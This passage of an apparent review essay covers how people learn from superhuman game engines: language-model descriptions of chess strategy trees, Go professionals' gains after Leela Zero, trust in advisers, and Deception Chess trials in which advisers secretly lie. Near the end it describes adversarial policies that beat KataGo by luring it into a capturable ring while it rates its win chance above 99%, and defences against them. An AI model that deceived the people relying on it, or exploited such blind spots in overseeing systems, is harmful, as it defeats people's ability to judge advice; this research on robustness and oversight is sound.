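The method starts with a partial strategy tree. When it is the player's turn, the tree contains only Stockfish's best move. When it is the opponent's turn, it contains the three best replies, and each of these needs an answer. If the player makes m moves and the tree includes k replies each time, the total number of moves in it is

1 + 2(k + k² + … + k^(m−1))

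Counting three replies at each of the opponent's turns, a puzzle in which the player moves twice contains 7 moves, compared with 3 in the main line alone. If the player moves four times, it contains 79 moves, compared with 7 in the main line.

A language model then receives the position and the tree, with instructions to describe the strategy so that another player can follow it and to "keep it short and sweet". Cui and colleagues also tried adding a list of concept keywords that name the ideas behind the solution. They also tried self-criticism, in which a model reads the description as if it were solving the puzzle, checks it against the tree and lists what is missing or unclear. The first model then rewrites the description.

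In one puzzle, a white rook on d6 gives check and Black should take it with the king. The description by OpenAI's model o3 covers White's three main replies. If White takes Black's queen, a pawn recaptures. If White's bishop takes a knight, Black takes White's queen. If White's knight gives check, a rook captures it. The plan is right, but o3 calls the rook on d6 a knight. After self-criticism, o3 corrected that error but put one of Black's rooks on the wrong square. When given only the concept keywords, o3 told Black to make an illegal capture with the queen.

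### Following the reply that the player handles worst

A test in which the opponent always plays the expected reply would reward a player who had simply memorised the main line. Cui and colleagues' test, Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing, works like this:

1. The player reads the description and makes a move.
2. Stockfish supplies the opponent's best replies, up to a chosen number.
3. The player answers each of them.
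4. The procedure continues from whichever of the resulting positions is worst for the player.
5. When the puzzle ends, Stockfish evaluates the final position, and Lichess's formula for the chance of winning turns the evaluation into a score:

1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368·cp))

An advantage of 300 centipawns therefore scores about 0.75. Lichess bases the formula on games between players rated 2300, so a weaker player with the same advantage might win less often.

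Converting centipawns to expected score matters because the same centipawn loss can be a disaster or almost irrelevant, depending on the position. A mistake that loses 300 centipawns in a level position lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.25, but the same mistake by a player who is 900 centipawns ahead lowers it only from 0.96 to 0.90.

Suppose a description explains what to do after two replies but not after a third. The player answers the first two well, reaching +500 and +450, and the third badly, reaching −100. If the puzzle ends there, the player scores 0.41. A test that followed only the first reply would have given 0.86.

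### Language models as players

Cui and colleagues first used two language models from 2025, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, as the players on 100 Lichess puzzles. Newer models, such as those that Bhaskar and colleagues compared with Queen, are probably much better at chess.

| What the player received | Score, o3 | Score, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
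| o3's description of the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same, after self-criticism | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| gpt-oss-120b's description of the tree | 0.795 | 0.619 |
| The same, after self-criticism | 0.678 | 0.525 |
| Perfect play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Players did better with every description based on the tree than with no help. There were 16 pairings of a description with a player, including descriptions that combined the tree with keywords. Players did worse with the description than with the tree itself in 11 pairings, equally well in one and better in four. The player in all four was gpt-oss-120b, so a weaker player may benefit more from having the tree explained.

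Keywords without moves helped o3 little. They helped gpt-oss-120b more, especially after o3 had turned them into a description, but Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added its own move suggestions to the description. Adding keywords to the tree didn't help much either. The models tended to add the concepts to the list of moves instead of using them to shorten it.

Self-criticism improved o3's descriptions but made gpt-oss-120b's worse. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, gpt-oss-120b's revised description begins with the correct capture, then adds a long, mistaken analysis that ends with the claim that Black is lost, when Black is winning.

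An experiment with xiangqi (Chinese chess) shows that a score also depends on the player. On 50 positions, o3 scored 0.083 without help, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the tree, while perfect play would have scored 0.651. The tree had brought o3 close to perfect play in chess, and it should have done the same in xiangqi if o3 had simply been carrying out the instructions. o3 seems to use the tree partly as a hint and rely on its own ability for the rest.

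### Thirty students

For the study with people, Cui and colleagues recruited 30 university students, 25 of whom reported Chess.com ratings of up to 2000. The 30 puzzles came from the book *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's description of the tree. The researchers rotated the conditions so that every puzzle appeared in all three. The text stayed below the board throughout.

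The students entered a move for every position they could reach by playing correctly against up to three replies per turn. The researchers could therefore score the same answers twice, once against only the opponent's best reply and once against the reply the student handled worst. Scoring stopped when a student chose a wrong move, because nobody was available to play on from the new position, and this makes the scores somewhat generous. To make the comparison fair, o3 played the same puzzles under the same rules.

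| | Students, best reply only | Students, worst of three | o3, best reply only | o3, worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both the book and o3's descriptions helped the students. o3's descriptions helped more against the best reply, but the book helped slightly more against the worst of three replies. When o3 was the player, it did better with its own descriptions than with the book in both cases. Language models may therefore be poor substitutes for people when researchers test which description is more useful.

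The students' averages have a margin of about ±0.13. If this is the standard deviation between students, as its size suggests, the gains over no help are probably real. But the differences between the two kinds of text, 0.031 in one direction and 0.018 in the other, could easily be due to chance.

The result also varied with the students' strength. Against the worst of three replies, o3's descriptions raised the average for students rated above 1300 only from 0.553 to 0.581, while the book raised it to 0.622. For students rated 800 or below, the average rose from 0.396 to 0.453 with o3's descriptions and to 0.494 with the book. These groups are small, though.

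Using its own descriptions, o3 played perfectly against the best reply. Surprisingly, the students given the same text closed only a little over half the gap between no help and perfect play. Some may have struggled with chess notation, and others may have trusted their own ideas more than the text.

### How much to say

One of the book's puzzles is the queen sacrifice from the start of this section. White's queen captures Black's knight on d5, and if Black's queen recaptures, a knight check on c7 forks the king and queen. The book's one-sentence explanation doesn't cover Black's other replies. The description by o3 also covers what to do if Black declines the queen, but it wrongly calls the captured knight a pawn.

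The students did slightly better with the book when the opponent varied the reply, which is where one would expect the fuller text to have its biggest advantage. Perhaps a student who knows the aim is a fork can work out what to do after an unexpected move, while a list of variations is harder to remember. The book's sentence also gives the moves, so this result doesn't conflict with the poor results for keywords alone.

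Another possible reason is that o3's text contained mistakes, which one student complained about. Hebbar and colleagues found that language models make factual errors especially often in tactical variations and long sequences of moves, which make up most of a description of a tree. Access to an engine and other chess tools didn't help GPT-5.4 find more of the important ideas, as it covered 44.6% of the experts' points without the tools and 44.0% with them.

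Cui and colleagues emphasise that descriptions in words are compact. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, the tree grew from 3 moves to 11 when the number of replies rose from one to five, while o3's description only about doubled in length. With six replies, some trees became too long for o3 to read. Descriptions and trees led to broadly similar scores as the number of replies grew.

The descriptions are shorter partly because the models sometimes dropped whole branches in longer puzzles. The comparison also overstates how compact the descriptions are, because the researchers stored the trees in JSON, a wordy data format. Chess books print variations much more briefly, and many players can read them. The students never saw the tree, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred a few lines of notation to a paragraph.

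The form of the instructions can matter as much as their length. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, gave 42 people the same strategy for an abstract clicking task, either as a flowchart or as two sentences listing the steps in order. People given the sentences followed the strategy in 85.2% of their clicks and took 21.0 seconds per decision, compared with 68.8% and 31.6 seconds for people given the flowchart. The flowchart only told people whether a click they were considering was allowed, so they had to think of the click themselves.

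Very short advice can work too. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that simple tips extracted by machine learning improved people's results in a kitchen-management game. But these tasks have no opponent, and a chess plan can be written as a plain list of steps only if the opponent's replies are forced.

### Longer plans and play without the text

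Forced replies are common in puzzles. According to Lichess' *new puzzles are here*, the site designed its puzzles to have "a single, crystal-clear solution". In ordinary play, several moves may be about equally good, and a plan may take much longer to pay off. AlphaZero's line beginning 37.Qc1 runs for fifteen single moves. If the opponent had three replies at each turn, a tree of that length would contain 6,559 moves, and a description would have to leave out nearly all of them. Cui and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a language model could choose which moves to include.

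The students also had the text in front of them for every move, and nobody tested them afterwards on new puzzles without it. Becker and colleagues designed their instructions for use during a decision because training on a simple task rarely carries over to harder ones.

A study of a simpler game provides some evidence about what people retain. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands so that people wouldn't recognise it. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. One group of 29 people studied examples with explanations based on these rules, and another 29 studied similar examples without explanations. Everyone then chose moves without help in rotated or mirrored versions of the positions they had seen before the lesson.

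The rule for winning in two moves is to make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none. People who had read it did significantly better on two-move positions than people who hadn't (p = 0.028). The rule for winning in one move made no difference. The rule for winning in three moves is to make one threat, let the opponent block it, and reach a position where the two-move rule applies. After studying explanations of this rule, people did worse on three-move positions than before (p = 0.005).

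The decline comes from one experiment, and the analysis included only people whose scores before the lesson were close to average. Three earlier experiments with undisguised noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Still, the decline suggests that teaching longer plans in words may do harm. Ai and colleagues think the three-move rule, although correct, did harm because people learned only part of it.

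## What Go and chess players learned from access to engines

Most of the experiments with human players described so far lasted a few hours or days, but Go professionals have had years to study superhuman programs. They can't use the programs during tournament games, so the records of those games show how they play unaided. Researchers have treated the programs' arrival as a natural experiment, comparing players before and after an event that the researchers did not arrange.

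In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with surprising moves that included move 37. Players could study AlphaGo's games, and in May 2017 DeepMind released 50 more that AlphaGo had played against itself, but nobody outside the company could run the program. The open-source engine Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017. Programmers built study tools around it, such as Lizzie, which shows several candidate moves for any position, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the gap between AlphaGo's win and Leela Zero's release to ask whether players learn from a program's moves alone or need to see more of how it chooses them.

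### Measuring the distance to the engine

Shin and colleagues collected 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. They had Leela Zero analyse each position and defined the "Human-AI Gap" as

Δ = V(s_E) − V(s_H)

Here s_E is the position after the engine's move, s_H is the position after the player's move, and V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the engine's move gives the player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points, higher than the median of 1.68 because a minority of large mistakes raised it.

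One weakness of this measure is that players learn from Leela Zero and are also scored against it, so a player who picked up one of its mistaken preferences would seem to have improved. The gap is still related to winning: an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), found an average gap of 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers. It also examined an online game in which a 13-year-old professional later confessed to using an engine. The player's average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in the others. So the measure can detect cheating, but a small gap doesn't prove that a player understands the moves.

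The gap between the professionals' play and the engine's hardly changed after AlphaGo's match. It narrowed clearly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in each player's first 50 moves. The professionals played no better than before from the 51st move to the 140th.

### Professionals in the army

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, which gave Shin and colleagues a comparison group. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. The researchers compared the change in these players' gap with the change among players who had access to engines. A negative number in the table means that players with access improved more.

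| Period compared with the time before AlphaGo's match | Difference in the gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.278 | 0.094 |

Only the second difference is statistically significant, and Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the engine's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions. But the 95% confidence interval for the first period runs from about −0.34 to +0.18, so the first effect could be as large as the second. The two estimates are only about 1.2 standard errors apart, though this figure is rough because it treats them as independent when they share the games from before the match. The study provides good evidence that players improved after Leela Zero came out and much weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves taught them nothing.

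Military service could also harm a player's game for reasons unrelated to engines. Shin and colleagues checked this with players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found no significant effect. That helps rule out other harms of service, but a player in the army in 2018 missed both Leela Zero and months of talking and playing with colleagues who were using it.

The date when players first had access to a superhuman engine is also uncertain. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, put it in February 2017, when an update gave an earlier program, Leela, the kind of learning AlphaGo used. They consider Leela the first public program to surpass the best humans. If they are right, players had a superhuman engine for the last eight months of the period when, according to Shin and colleagues, they could see only AlphaGo's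 moves.

### Was it the reasoning?

Along with its analysis, Leela Zero gave players a superhuman opponent at any hour, an instant evaluation of every move and an unlimited supply of openings to memorise, all on the same day. By then, professionals had also had 18 months to study AlphaGo's games, and the benefit of doing so may have been slow to appear.

Memorisation would explain why the gains stopped after the first 50 moves, since positions recur in the opening but rarely in the middle of a game. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to learn from. This is plausible, but a player who had understood the engine's reasoning should be able to apply some of it in an unfamiliar position.

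The essayist Henrik Karlsson isn't sure that open-source engines helped Go players by showing them the engine's reasoning. His impression from Go forums on Reddit is that people who use Lizzie don't look at the reasoning much, and instead look for moves where the winning percentage suddenly drops so that they can work on their biggest mistakes. He suggests that the engines may have helped by letting people see so many examples of the engine's play that they could bypass reasoning altogether. People simplify positions with rules they can explain, and those rules may have been holding them back. Karlsson sees a parallel in the young chess grandmasters who, he says, reached that level largely by playing speed chess online for ten or more hours a day.

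A strong amateur answered in the comments that casual players on Reddit are a poor guide to how professionals study. In the commenter's example, the engine recommends move X, which seems bad because the opponent can reply with Y, yet in the engine's line the opponent plays something else. The player enters Y, follows the engine's answer and discovers that Y fails because of one particular stone. The player then knows to look for that stone before playing X. Players can't test moves this way with only a record of AlphaGo's games. The commenter thinks this kind of questioning may be what Shin and colleagues mean by reasoning, and that it fits with Karlsson's idea, because working through many such lines also trains pattern recognition.

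This reply makes the researchers' conclusion more believable, but also narrower. The engine supplies moves and percentages, and the player works out the reason. Choi and colleagues, who studied the same generation of programs, say that AI does not yet explain why one choice is better than another, so they don't count what the other team calls reasoning as an explanation. We can't learn from the Go results whether saliency maps, named reasons or written commentary would help, because Lizzie provided none of them.

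Professionals' accounts don't settle the question. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, who treats a fall in win probability from 60% to 40% as an error and a fall from 80% to 20% as a critical mistake. He says that discussing games with colleagues to find such moves became "almost meaningless" once engines could point them out. This sounds like the habit Karlsson noticed on Reddit. But Shin Jinseo also describes studying the engine's suggestions and reviewing other positions, as the commenter would expect.

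A direct test would give one group of players an engine that shows only its best move and another group an engine that also shows percentages and variations, with equal time to practise. This test was not possible in any of these studies because they used historical games.

### Practice with a machine that shows only its move

There is good evidence that people can improve by playing against a computer that explains nothing. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had to wait until after 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared the two groups in *Training with AI*. The working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. The final sample had over 20,000 players and 500,000 games, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Training with AI* page.

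Western European players improved after 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up after 1989. As Choi and colleagues point out, these machines offered a single move and no further information, so the improvement came from exposure and not from explanation. Other details also suggest that practice was the cause:

- Early machines were better opponents for a person playing White, and players improved more with White than with Black.
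- Players with few chess events nearby gained more than those who had plenty of human opponents.
- Only players weaker than the machines of the time benefited.

Players with access to chess computers were worse at punishing an opponent's blunder, probably because the machines they practised with didn't make the kind of mistake people make when they lose concentration.

Choi and colleagues tried to rule out practice as the reason for the gains in Go. They looked at the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older kind of program rated just below 2000, when the best humans were rated about 3800. Professionals' moves didn't improve afterwards, so they conclude that players later learned from the engines' superior play, not from extra practice.

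But this check can't distinguish between the two. If computers help only players weaker than the computer, as they did in chess, professionals would have gained nothing from practising against Crazy Stone but might still have gained a lot from practising against Leela Zero with the analysis switched off.

### Who gained, and when in the game

Choi and colleagues analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games, or 749,190 moves, played from 2015 to 2019 by 1,241 players from several countries. Before February 2017, a player's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 31%.

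The change was gradual. When the analysis allowed for trends, the gain was 0.22 points in the first quarter after Leela's release and grew by about 0.12 points a quarter. Most of the gain therefore came after Leela Zero had also been released, so the two teams' results conflict less than their starting dates do.

Players under about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. This gap probably understates the engines' effect on the younger players, because the older players used engines too and there was no comparison group without them. Players in China and South Korea gained more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Professionals of every strength improved, the weakest by up to 49%, compared with 45% for the strongest.

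Younger players' share of wins against older opponents also rose, from 53.1% to 58.5%. The researchers attribute only about a fifth of the effect on winning to the quality of the first 30 moves.

The younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of the game, but only 0.050 over the first 180. Since each player makes half the moves, the total was about 3.0 points by move 30 and 4.5 by move 180, so roughly two-thirds of the extra gain came in the first sixth of those moves. Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, which is greatest when the board is nearly empty and players depend most on convention, but memorised openings would produce the same pattern.

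Players also chose the engine's top-ranked move more often. This increase was 3.1 percentage points larger among younger players, while the increase in choosing any of the engine's top five moves was only 1.8 points larger. The researchers take this as a sign that people learned the best move. The same pattern would also be expected if players had memorised moves, so testing whether they could explain why the top-ranked move was better would have been more informative.

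### Better moves and unfamiliar ones

Shin, Kim and two other researchers later studied 5.8 million decisions made by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became more common and more closely associated with good play.

Karlsson first thought the graph showed that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest of the earlier era. He corrected this when a reader pointed out that the narrow band around the line showed the uncertainty of the average, not the range of players. The graph showed that the average had improved, but not how much the weakest players had improved.

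According to Karlsson, about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from the engine. The other 60% came from moves that differed from the engine's choice but were still better than before. This is the best evidence that professionals were doing more than copying. It isn't conclusive, because engines recommend different moves, and a player who had memorised one engine's choice could seem to be thinking independently when compared against another. The first person to try an engine's idea in a tournament would also appear to be an innovator.

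Karlsson guesses that AlphaGo's success made players reconsider moves they had dismissed. If so, they benefited partly just from knowing that such moves could work. The same may be true of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles.

### Everyone plays the same corners

The engines also made professionals play more alike. Go games usually open in the corners, where players follow standard sequences called joseki that should leave both sides about equally well off. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021, counting the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern.

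For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns had made up between 8% and 13% of play. After 2017 they rose to as much as 37%. The pattern that became the most popular had been almost unknown before the engines, and it soon accounted for 18.7% of play on its own. The researchers also used a standard measure of concentration,

H = Σ p_i²

where p_i is the share of pattern i. If players choose equally among n patterns, H is 1/n. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if the professionals had gone from choosing equally among 200 patterns to choosing among 20.

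By the engine's estimate, the new patterns are better balanced, and players now spend less time on them and more on the later parts of the game, which they can't prepare in the same way. But players who used to prefer a slightly inferior pattern because it suited their style have largely given it up.

The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the corners started by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because "AI does not explain", only highly skilled players can work out what its suggestions mean and how to continue after them. That may be right, but they did not measure understanding. Top players may instead have more time and more reason to prepare the latest openings, since their opponents are doing the same. This result is consistent with the earlier finding that weaker professionals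 improved slightly more, because a player can change openings a great deal and gain only a little from it.

Something similar may be happening among ordinary chess players. In *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), Riedl and Bogert grouped users of an online chess platform by how much engine feedback they had received. Groups with more feedback used less diverse openings, with a correlation of −0.59. Players choose whether to ask for feedback, so the heavy users may have differed in other ways. To better judge whether feedback caused the difference, they also compared the diversity of openings across the whole platform just before and just after changes to the feedback feature, using changes to unrelated features as a benchmark. Their data cover only access to feedback, so they don't show whether players who understood the reasons for a recommended opening would have been more willing to depart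 from it.

Go openings have changed before. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied more than 118,000 games played over four centuries and found several distinct eras.

### More left unsettled

Professionals have also changed how they handle the board as a whole. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli and colleagues measure "strategic tension", which is high when the fates of many areas depend on each other. A script repeatedly places a stone at random and records which groups and contested areas change in KataGo's forecast of who will own each point. Areas whose forecasts change together get a strong link, adjusted for distance and a few other features.

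The links form a table of numbers. The tension is the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly a disturbance can spread through the whole network. In a simplified case, two areas joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three areas all linked to each other with strength 1 have a tension of 2.

The researchers measured tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed higher than it was before, which brings professional play closer to that of the engines. Better play alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners' games are the most tense, with many small, unsettled fights.

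The rise began around 2008, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement after Crazy Stone's release in 2015. It seems at least as likely that professionals were already moving towards more complicated games for their own reasons, and that AlphaGo sped this up. The paper's main statistical evidence for the rise is a straight line fitted through twelve periods, which can't distinguish between these two explanations.

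More tension also doesn't necessarily mean better play. Random moves produce more of it than either professionals or Leela Zero do, and in balanced positions professionals' mistake rate rises through the late middlegame as fights accumulate. That fits with Shin and colleagues finding no improvement in that phase. Professionals may have learned from engines to leave more of the board unsettled without learning to handle the resulting positions as an engine would. This finding is about style, and it does not show whether professionals learned that style from the engine's variations or from seeing its games.

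### Chess had no sudden jump

If the arrival of a new kind of engine were enough to make experts better, something similar should have happened in chess after AlphaZero. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. The youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The neural engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, "at least, not yet". (The introduction to the same paper describes marked improvement at both points, which doesn't match these results.)

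The contrast with Go is probably because chess players already had strong engines before the neural ones arrived. By the early 2000s, chess professionals could run an engine at home that they couldn't beat, and it gave them evaluations and variations much as Leela Zero later did for Go players. The neural engines were stronger, but they didn't give chess players a new way to study. Go professionals went from programs they could easily beat to superhuman analysis within about two years.

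Neural engines may still have changed how the best chess players play. Bilalić and colleagues open their paper with a remark from June 2019 by Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, who called AlphaZero his hero and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Carlsen could not run AlphaZero on positions he chose, so anything he learned directly from it came from its published games. A change in style might not show up in the average quality of his moves.

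## When players should follow an engine: trust, and moves they can carry out

Go professionals did well to copy the engines' openings, because the engines were nearly always right. Knowing when not to follow an engine is harder. Trust is a person's opinion of an adviser, which a questionnaire can measure, while reliance is whether the person acts on the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

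Relying on an engine appropriately means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A player's rate of agreement with the engine doesn't measure this. Suppose an engine is right in 18 of 20 positions. One player follows only those 18 recommendations, while another follows 16 of them and both of the wrong ones. Both agree with the engine 90% of the time, but the first relies on it appropriately in all 20 positions and the second in only 16.

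How much people say they trust an AI is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In an experiment outside games, Spillner and colleagues had 300 people predict which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. Participants' reported trust correlated only weakly with their reliance. Some participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, as a chess player might think about a position before switching on the engine. This common remedy for overreliance didn't reduce it here. Explanations increased reported trust only among the participants who had to answer first.

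### Advice without reasons

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, measured how much 102 tournament players in Lebanon relied on advice. For each of 20 chess positions, the players chose one of four answers about who stood better and by how much. They then saw another person's answers, without reasons, and could change their own. One adviser was rated 2335 and was right 75% of the time. The other was a casual player who was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some participants knew which adviser they had, and the rest knew only that the two were equally likely.

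The table shows what players did when they disagreed with the adviser.

| Adviser | Weaker players: kept their answer | Weaker players: copied the adviser | Stronger players: kept their answer | Stronger players: copied the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be rated 2335 | 46.8% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Known to be a casual player | 78.8% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Unknown | 64.3% | 27.3% | 79.7% | 15.3% |

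Underreliance was the bigger problem. A player who always copied the strong adviser would have scored 75% on those positions. Across both versions of the experiment, the stronger half of the players scored only 50.8% after seeing its answers, and the weaker half scored 42.5%. People may be cautious with programs as well. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports that even novices at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, did not blindly follow a program's advice.

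The chess players used the adviser's reputation sensibly, but the researchers found no evidence that the players could tell good advice from bad without it. This is a problem for anyone studying with a superhuman engine, because its excellent reputation doesn't help them spot the few positions where it is wrong. They can only catch those mistakes from the advice itself or from their own analysis.

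### Arguments from dishonest advisers

Reasons might help players catch mistakes, but a dishonest adviser can give reasons too. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a trial in which three stronger players advised a weak player, Alex, against a computer. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose. All three could argue for the moves they suggested.

Alex won, but ended the game 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. A liar warned that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a safer move. The liar had invented the danger, but an engine later showed that it was real. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but Alex found this suspicious and refused.

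Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggestions than to come up with them. This is encouraging, but the computer was weak and the liars spent the first half of the game giving good advice to win Alex's confidence. In the only other game Zane organised, the player was new to chess and short of time, captured a rook on a liar's advice despite the honest adviser's protests, and lost the queen and then the game. Two games are too few to establish how often people recognise bad arguments, but they suggest that the task gets harder as the gap in skill widens. The gap between a club player and Stockfish is far wider than the gap in either game.

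### Deciding when to take over

Another approach is to show people how a program behaves when its choice matters most, so that they can decide when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, count a state s as critical if

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

where Q is the expected reward, as in HIGHLIGHTS, |A| is the number of actions, and t is a threshold. In other words, the best action has to be much better than the average one. Chess causes the same problem here as for HIGHLIGHTS, because most positions would count as critical.

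Their first study measured how much 72 people, split into six groups, trusted a program that played the video game Pong. One group learned only that the program won 95% of the time. The researchers showed each of the other groups a set of critical states they had put together, which was either all correct or had one kind of flaw. People who saw the program make a wrong move trusted it significantly less than those who saw no flaws (p < 0.0001). Subtler flaws, such as a missing critical state, did not significantly change trust. Almost half of the people who had seen the program handle both kinds of critical situation correctly still said they would take control in one of them.

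In the second study, 60 people compared two agents in a driving simulator. The better agent crashed about once every 700 steps and the weaker one about once every 640, and the weaker one failed in some simple situations that the better one had mastered. Each person saw ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of driving. Those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the weaker agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no such difference. The critical-states group also rated the weaker agent as less trustworthy, but the difference was not significant.

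This is some evidence that a strategy summary can improve reliance as well as understanding. But participants only rated how likely they would be to take over, and the main result combines seven situations, so it doesn't show that they would have taken over in the situations the weaker agent couldn't handle. Huang and colleagues also assume that the viewer knows the task well enough to recognise a mistake. With a superhuman engine, that seems possible only if a human can see the mistake.

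### A losing position scored at 99%

Superhuman Go engines do make mistakes of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

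The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

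One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, this researcher won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Other people have since used the method to beat several other leading engines. This is an unusually clear case of people learning a strategy from a machine's moves and using it unaided, though the strategy is much simpler than the plans that Schut and colleagues showed to grandmasters.

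### Would an explanation have revealed the weakness?

Enthusiasts and professionals had studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. So KataGo's scores and variations had not revealed it. The ownership map probably wouldn't have helped either, because a network that evaluated the ring as safe would presumably have shaded it as safe.

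Other methods would need someone to find the right position first. A summary of KataGo's most important moments would probably leave these positions out, because an engine that estimates its chance of winning at 99% is unlikely to rate any of its moves as critical. Nobody had a reason to probe the network for rings. A language model given KataGo's score and main line would most likely have written a fluent account of why KataGo was winning.

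Once the adversary had found such positions, researchers could investigate the cause more easily. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. KataGo's activity was similar in both up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels differed strongly. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions with rings, and this changed the same channels. A saliency map might also have shown that KataGo's evaluation depended oddly on whether the ring was complete, but the researchers did not test this.

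A strong player looking at one of these positions might have noticed that the ring was in danger, whatever the engine's score. Finding the position was the hard part, and it took a program that searched for ways to win instead of explanations. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little work on whether chess programs can detect when their own analysis is unreliable. A warning that its analysis was unreliable would have been more useful to KataGo's users than a better explanation of why it preferred a move.

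### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against an updated network that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was the developers' method, which by then had been given more time to work. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

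| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example positions (December 2023 network) | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
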